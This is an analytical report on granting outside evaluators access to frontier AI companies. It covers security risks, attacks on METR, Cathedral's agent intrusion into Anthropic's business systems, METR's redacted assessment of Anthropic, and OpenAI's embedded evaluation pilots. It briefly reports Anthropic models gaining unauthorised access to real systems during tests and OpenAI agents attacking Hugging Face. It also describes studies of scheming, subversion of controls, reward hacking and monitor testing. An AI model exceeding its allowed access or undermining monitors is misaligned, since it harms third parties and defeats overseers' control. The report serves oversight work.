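The paper concludes that changing internals carries the most risk, which fits its ratings. It also concludes that queries and evaluation data carry the least, which doesn't fit, since both have a high rating and configuration has no high rating. The paper says stolen credentials make every kind of access more dangerous, yet it gives them no rating for connected tools, an access type that includes login tokens. It describes the ratings as indicative and open to change.

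A more serious problem for deciding what evaluators may see is that "reading internals" covers both activations and weights. A company can share activations without sharing weights, and activations were enough for Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors. Hurel and colleagues separate the two when they define access levels, but not when they rate the risks. A security team that used only the ratings would treat a request for one layer of activations like a request for the whole model.

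The ratings also don't measure how often anything goes wrong, and most of the paper's examples have nothing to do with evaluation. The closest example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and someone then published all of it, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against handing out copies of weights, but it provides little evidence about the risk from an evaluator who never receives them.

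### The controls RUSI proposes

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of these risks. Against theft, they suggest computing environments that data cannot leave, logs of every session, background checks on evaluators and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Against stolen credentials, they suggest physical security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Accounts should expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to close them. Evaluators should promptly report breaches and dangerous model abilities to the developer, and developers should protect good-faith researchers from legal liability.

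The paper assigns every technical control to developers and makes most of the other controls a joint responsibility. So if a company refuses evaluators access because it has no safe way to provide it, that is partly because the company hasn't finished its own share of the controls.

The list has no entry for tampering, although the matrix treats the power to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. The nearest measure, fine-tuning in an isolated environment, is listed under jailbreaks. Some controls would also make an evaluation worse. A developer that reviews an evaluator's queries for signs of distillation learns what the evaluator is testing. A time limit on attacks against the safeguards could easily be shorter than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues want. Companies and evaluators have no common standard for settling these conflicts. According to RUSI's *Key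 Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event in May 2026, the field still had no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

### Two attacks on METR

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its systems earlier that year. METR divides its data into four categories. The two less sensitive ones are published material and unpublished work on public models. One of the more sensitive categories covers outputs from private models and the credentials for using those models. The other covers company secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps both behind internal barriers.

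In March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models and charges the use to an account. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server running an app whose login check had failed without warning. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key worked only for public models. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR.

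METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work looks like abuse. It runs huge numbers of queries and gets many strange errors when it tests unreleased models. It also wasn't paying for the credits and couldn't set a spending limit on that key. Other evaluators, and companies that monitor their accounts for unusual activity, probably also have trouble telling abuse from normal use.

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials. METR turned off nearly all its public services and suspended its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack.

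Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held data only from non-sensitive models, but it also held some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data.

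METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information. Calif, a security firm that METR hired, confirmed METR's findings on the March theft. Still, this is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with.

METR tightened its rules on keeping credentials or data on outside machines. Researchers now go through a security review before putting an app on the public internet. METR also separated its public services from its internal systems, added spending alerts where it could, made credentials expire sooner, and hired a security lead.

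A security team can fairly object that an evaluator with access to unreleased models learned from a stranger about a hole in its defences. The barriers limited the March loss to something anyone can buy, but they worked less well in May because sensitive data was already outside them. But none of METR's categories includes model weights, so even a thief who took everything would apparently not have had the model itself. A stolen key to an unreleased model would be dangerous, but the developer could cancel it.

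An evaluator's mistakes can also harm people outside both organisations. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither company knew of the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The tests ran on computers separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data, which helped protect Anthropic but not the organisations whose systems the models entered.

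### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Outsiders other than evaluators also have ways into an AI company. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Cathedral was working under a program in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems. It got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

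Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

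The Washington Post first reported that Cathedral, an AI startup founded by a former DOGE member, claimed to have breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the report in Chinese. The systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the breach's importance for national security, not fully following the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

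Both companies have an interest in how people see the case, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he called third-party software a problem for companies in general.

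The case supports the security team's argument because an evaluator is a kind of supplier, and a supplier's weakness can expose a company that defends its own software well. Small leaks can also combine. Fortune (2026) reports that the group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April guessed the model's location partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

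Cathedral didn't need an evaluator to get in, because Anthropic had already connected ordinary business software to systems that contained discussions of its most advanced models. A company deciding whether to admit an evaluator therefore needs to ask how much risk the evaluator would add to what its other suppliers already create. If attackers already have easier routes, a well-guarded connection for an evaluator may add little risk.

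### Ways to lower the cost

The strictest physical option is to have evaluators work in a supervised room at the company. They leave their phones outside, use machines with no internet connection and take out only notes that staff have checked. Remote attackers then have no evaluator account to steal. But nobody can check what people remember, which could include a valuable training method. An evaluator could also be dishonest, or someone could threaten or bribe one.

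A supervised room rules out tests that need the evaluator's own computing cluster, and it makes long tests difficult. METR's on-site investigation at OpenAI took six days, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so a test that runs for weeks would not have fitted. The room also excludes people who can't travel or pass the company's checks, which may include nationality. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order would seem to cover foreign evaluators.

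A company can instead lend evaluators its own laptops. It can then choose the software, block copying to other machines, watch for intruders and erase a laptop if someone loses it. This would make an accident like METR's in March less likely, since an evaluator couldn't easily move a key to a personal server. Attackers can still trick the person using the laptop, and anyone can photograph its screen. The company may also be able to read everything the evaluator writes, including early drafts of criticism, so the laptop is unsuitable for confidential interviews with employees. The evaluator also needs the company's approval to run its own test software.

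An evaluator can query a model over a network while its weights stay on the company's servers. But Hurel and colleagues point out that researchers have stolen part of a commercial language model through queries. A company can make this harder by limiting the number of queries or withholding exact token probabilities, but an evaluator looking for rare failures needs many queries and exact probabilities. The model's answers are also stored on the evaluator's computers, and METR's database contained this sort of material.

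An ordinary query interface rules out any test that uses activations or gradients, and a richer one allows only the operations its designers included. The developer also receives every test question, so an evaluator who wants to keep them secret has to trust the developer not to save or train on them. And the evaluator can't easily confirm that the answers come from the model it asked to test.

Protected hardware could solve some of these problems. In "confidential computing", a processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the person running the machine can't read them. It also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which others can check before sending it any data. A developer could supply encrypted weights and an evaluator encrypted tests. The processor would decrypt both internally, run a program that both sides had approved, and release only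 the agreed results. In principle, neither side sees the other's material. If the signed record also identifies the weights, the developer can't secretly substitute another model.

Everyone still has to trust the maker of the chip. An attacker may be able to learn secrets from side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, and a badly designed program could leak parts of the weights in its results. Protected hardware also makes open-ended research difficult, because someone exploring a model's internals usually chooses the next step after seeing the last result, and each new program needs approval from both sides. In Gekker and colleagues' agenda, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, which still has to be designed and built, came eighth.

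### When access is worth the risk

None of these measures eliminates the risk of theft, so a company has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of a better evaluation. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious flaw, which would cause 100 units of harm. With limited access, evaluators would detect the flaw 40% of the time, and with deeper access 70% of the time. The average harm that deeper access prevents is:

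0.05 × (0.70 − 0.40) × 100 = 1.5 units

Suppose also that theft of the model would cause 200 units of harm. Deeper access then reduces expected harm overall only if it raises the chance of theft by less than 0.75 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 200).

This assumes that the company fixes every flaw the evaluators detect, that each fix works and comes before any harm, and that an undetected flaw always causes the full 100 units. It ignores false alarms, the price of the evaluation and any tendency of companies to take more care when they expect an inspection. It also puts both harms on one scale and treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to its average harm, which many people would dispute.

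Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions matter:

| Change to the example | Benefit | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.75 points |
| The company fixes only half of the flaws detected | 0.75 | 0.375 points |
| The chance of a serious flaw is 1% | 0.3 | 0.15 points |
| Safer remote access already detects 65% | 0.25 | 0.125 points |
| The company counts only 20 of the 100 units as its own loss | 0.3 | 0.15 points |

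If a company ignores what evaluators find, it takes on the risk of theft without the benefit. If remote access already catches most flaws, deeper access has to meet a much stricter limit. The same applies to a second evaluator who would mostly find what the first one found. The last row describes a conflict of interest. Much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people, while a theft hurts the company directly, so a company may refuse access that would be worthwhile for society.

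Nobody has a good estimate of how much an evaluator adds to the chance of theft. RUSI's ratings aren't probabilities, and METR's two incidents come from a single organisation. A rise of 0.75 percentage points means about one extra theft for every 133 such arrangements. At that rate, there would still be a 47% chance of no extra theft in a hundred arrangements, so even a long record without thefts would not prove that the risk was acceptable.

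The calculation is still useful for comparing security measures. Suppose deeper access without special precautions adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of theft. The expected loss is then 1.6 units, slightly more than the benefit of 1.5, so the company should refuse access. Now suppose a supervised room halves the added risk to 0.4 points but makes testing harder, so evaluators detect only 60% of flaws. The benefit falls to 1.0 unit and the expected loss to 0.8, so access becomes worthwhile even though the evaluation is worse.

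## METR's redacted report on Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with some of the access its staff have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to starting without waiting for other companies.

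METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. On 5 November it published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had accepted the security risk of letting METR in, so security and safety now conflicted over what METR could publish.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's six-person team has nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic also gave the team office space and company hardware, which should keep sensitive material off METR's own systems, which had two security incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, the biosecurity group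 SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The evaluator then reviews the material on the public's behalf, but this works only to the extent that the evaluator can disclose what it saw.

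METR had published its own approach to risk assessment the day before. It includes a right to describe limits, which lets an evaluator tell the public what it was not shown or not allowed to print. In the November project, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That seems wider than the narrow redactions described in the October announcement. But METR began this project two months before the announcement, so the report may not show how the new terms will work.

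METR had worked with Anthropic under different terms earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, METR (2026) summarised a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, dealt with the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions.

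| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' most capable internal models, among other things | Redaction | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Mythos 5.1 summary | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days with the model | Review and editing, with METR approving the final text | Not stated |
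| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| November assessment | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's formal powers were a poor guide to how much it withheld from readers. It removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but a great deal from the assessment for which METR had far more information. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review from a single company document, so they had few secrets to reveal, whereas an evaluator who sees a company's training records can hardly explain a conclusion without touching on some. Deeper access improves the evaluator's judgement, but it can also mean that less of the supporting evidence can be published.

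### Eleven weeks of internal data

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities may arrive before the company has safeguards for them, and outsiders have less time to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October.

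The data covered the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

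Commentators give different accounts of whether METR's staff could use Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that they did not have unrestricted access, which could mean limited access or none. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models. METR's list of what Anthropic provided supports Brinsa, since it includes scores for internal models but not use of them.

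METR could analyse Anthropic's benchmark scores, but apparently couldn't rerun the tests on the unreleased models. In terms of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, this part of the work relied on the company's word. It's hard to guess which way a company would want to distort such scores, because a high rate of improvement might impress investors but also alarm regulators.

### About twice the earlier rate

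Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results on many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

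The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly accelerated, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

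METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

Including unreleased models changed the analysis. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace. The internal scores made a lasting change in pace look more plausible, and the benchmark estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9.

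METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the rate went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. It thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher suggested that hiring was probably the biggest cause, but the staff had no consensus.

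Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the training run, so the company as a whole could be only twice as fast even if its employees do their own work 12 times faster.

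Later accounts of the finding left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers who wanted to judge how reliable that number was had to consult the report, from which Anthropic had removed much of the information they needed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that could help rival developers speed up. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the report describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing the confidential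 material.

The most important redaction may be in the analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is anything that would stop research from speeding up further however good the AI became, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine much of the benchmark evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, but not the reasons to think it will keep accelerating. A government deciding whether to slow AI development would probably care more about those reasons.

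Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR's overall judgement partly supports this, since its range of unsurprising values starts at 1.3, while the benchmark analyses go down to 1.1. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders who saw the full evidence might have been better informed and still disagreed.

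Anthropic justified these redactions by only one of the three reasons for secrecy, the danger of helping competitors. Its October announcement had also mentioned malicious actors. The narrower reason fits the data METR received. Details of how Anthropic divides its computing power between stages of training would be valuable to a rival but of little use to a thief trying to reach the weights.

The redaction protects Anthropic's business, which is the usual reason companies keep such secrets, but it may also protect the public. If faster AI research is dangerous, as Amodei argued in September when he called on the industry to slow down, then helping other developers speed up would harm the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redaction.

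Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on severe risks, defended the redactions in a post on X, according to Brinsa's account of AP's reporting. He called the details commercially sensitive and warned that rivals could learn from them how to speed up their own research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

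This is a good argument for withholding a training method or the exact size of a training run, but a weaker one for withholding broad results, such as whether computing power was the main limit on research. METR might have been able to state those results without figures. Since technical advantages fade, a redaction that expired after a fixed period would protect most of the same value and let readers eventually see the material.

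Anthropic does not seem to have made most of the redactions to avoid embarrassment, because it let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. Outsiders cannot rule out that motive for particular items. METR's table makes it harder to hide an embarrassing fact, because someone who had seen the redacted material wrote the descriptions of it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, had a public version and a private one, and METR read both. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

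According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the true value was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

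The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate, but it was equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.2, which would have called for a very different reaction. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while METR's benchmark interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. No available method could determine whether the company's acceleration was above or below 2.

The side mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

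In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which came close to contradicting the August report.

Cotra went further, concluding from the published report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. Her conclusion depends on disputable details. METR's baseline covers March 2024 to October 2025, which may not include the fastest rate before AI contributed much. And if AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8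 times the baseline, which a strict reader could say is not a doubling.

Omitting the August estimate is hard to justify except as a way to avoid awkward consequences. The figure, 1.97, would not help a thief and would be of little use to a competitor, who already knew that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and would not learn how from the number. Anthropic also let METR publish it in November. The omission may not have been deliberate, since people who write about a threshold often report only whether they have crossed it. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which was a fair reason for caution, but it could have published the estimate and explained its doubt.

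This kind of omission is also harder to detect than a redaction, because "not yet by a factor of 2" reads like a complete answer. Readers learned how close the estimate was only because someone who had seen the private version was free to say so.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Six weeks before METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She wrote in a personal capacity about the danger of humans losing control of AI.

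Cotra doubts the whole idea of auditing, because a claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and AI companies' statements about losing control are mostly too vague for that. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort confirming companies' claims and more producing evidence, by forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them. As in any science, other people should get to see that evidence. They would still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

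She expects three benefits:

- companies would learn how others handle safety in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely manage through private channels;
- scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe and gain less from speed, could take part in setting standards;
- readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

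METR's November report falls well short of this standard, as METR more or less acknowledged. It wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", a remark Brinsa quotes. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside scientist would have wanted to check that judgement.

Cotra's first benefit, that other companies learn how Anthropic works, is also what Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the evidence concerns safety methods, because the public gains if a rival copies Anthropic's way of monitoring its models. The evidence in the November report mostly concerned how quickly Anthropic can make more capable models, and the public may lose if a rival copies that. So the first benefit gives little reason to publish it. The other two benefits still apply in full,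 but they don't require every competitor to see the evidence. A second evaluator could provide part of both by reading the unredacted report and publishing an independent opinion.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be completely transparent, because they have limited staff and companies have trade secrets. She says METR came close in its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its methods for that investigation but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can, which isn't possible with the redacted report on Anthropic.

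### Whether METR is independent enough

The more readers have to rely on METR's judgement, the more its independence matters. The blogger SE Gyges had attacked that independence on 16 September, shortly after Amodei's pledge, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

The most serious concern is METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

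METR's financial ties are another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, their main product. Gyges also traces $10 million that METR received through a RAND program to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the money was always intended for METR but concedes he can't prove it.

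Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. And it has no authority, since Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. He finds Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors misleading because they work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them.

METR discloses on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR's partial disclosure lets readers discount its findings, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

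METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its disclosures are, because it raised problems that a friendly evaluator could easily have ignored. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

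The November report is a weaker test. Its main finding, that AI research was accelerating, matched what Amodei had said publicly since September, so Anthropic had less reason to resent it. METR's criticism of the August wording was more awkward for the company. Still, in both the May and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR has not yet publicly concluded that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use, which is when the company would be most tempted to withdraw METR's access.

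Gyges's objection about staffing holds up reasonably well. With about 15 interviews, two and a half full-time people could estimate a trend from data the company supplied, but they could not have supervised a company of that size. The objection about authority is the strongest because none of the October terms addresses it. METR can tell the public that Anthropic removed something, but it can't make Anthropic restore it.

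Governments might be able to read the full report. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He wants the US Congress to read the unredacted text, and he backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally compel the company to hand over documents.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text of the report, and the company refused on 4 December. Anthropic's published reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. Because the committee doesn't train models, that reason applies only if the text might leak or the committee might publish it. Those are reasonable worries about a body that does much of its work in public. But Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the same evidence in confidence, and it could have offered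 the committee's members a similar arrangement.

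## OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, just after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise also followed news that OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The phrase "employee-like" doesn't make clear how much access evaluators would get, since the need-to-know rule applies to employees too and most staff at a well-guarded company have no access to the model weights.

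Ten days later OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to examine its safety cases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity well enough. It is made up of safety claims, which are statements about a model that are specific enough to test against evidence. This specificity partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies' statements are too vague to verify. OpenAI also says access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". Its terms give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

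On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### The four pilots

Apollo is to send six people for four months. It studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Here it will look for one kind of scheming, which it calls subversion: attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment (their training to act as intended) or the controls on them. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that a developer can't safely continue unless it can confidently make four claims:

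- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI gave Apollo almost the same four claims to assess. Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the rest.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of METR's work with OpenAI. METR will start with OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will sample saved checkpoints, records of the model's work and monitoring records from that run to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second project, to test the monitors that watch OpenAI's models.

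Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller task. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety case documents. Six weeks is about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues set.

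Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that reports mainly to OpenAI gives the public much less of a check on OpenAI.

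### The protocol, clause by clause

OpenAI's protocol has six parts, and the evaluators' own accounts show how several of them work in practice.

OpenAI and each evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will examine, so a thief who took over one evaluator's account would reach only part of OpenAI's secrets. But an evaluator who finds a lead outside that material must ask permission to follow it. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to grant more access, although disclosing a refusal in the final report comes too late to help the investigation.

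The secure on-site environment keeps sensitive material off evaluators' own machines, which attackers targeted this year at METR. OpenAI provides the devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and pays for the computing power. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models. If an important test needs software that OpenAI won't allow on its machines, Transluce can't run the test there and might miss what it would have found. A company could also use staff approval to keep out a harsh critic.

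Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets the two sides argue about confidential material without describing it in public, but a two-week argument over access would use up a third of Transluce's pilot. The committee is also part of the organisation under assessment, so it is less independent than a regulator, though more independent than a manager whose project is at stake.

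The rules on talking to employees are the tightest. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, NPR reports, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Security teams worry about these conversations because they can reveal a training method. But the employee with the most alarming story may be the least willing to tell it with the company's knowledge. This seems especially likely at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October, including METR's technical contact in an earlier investigation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

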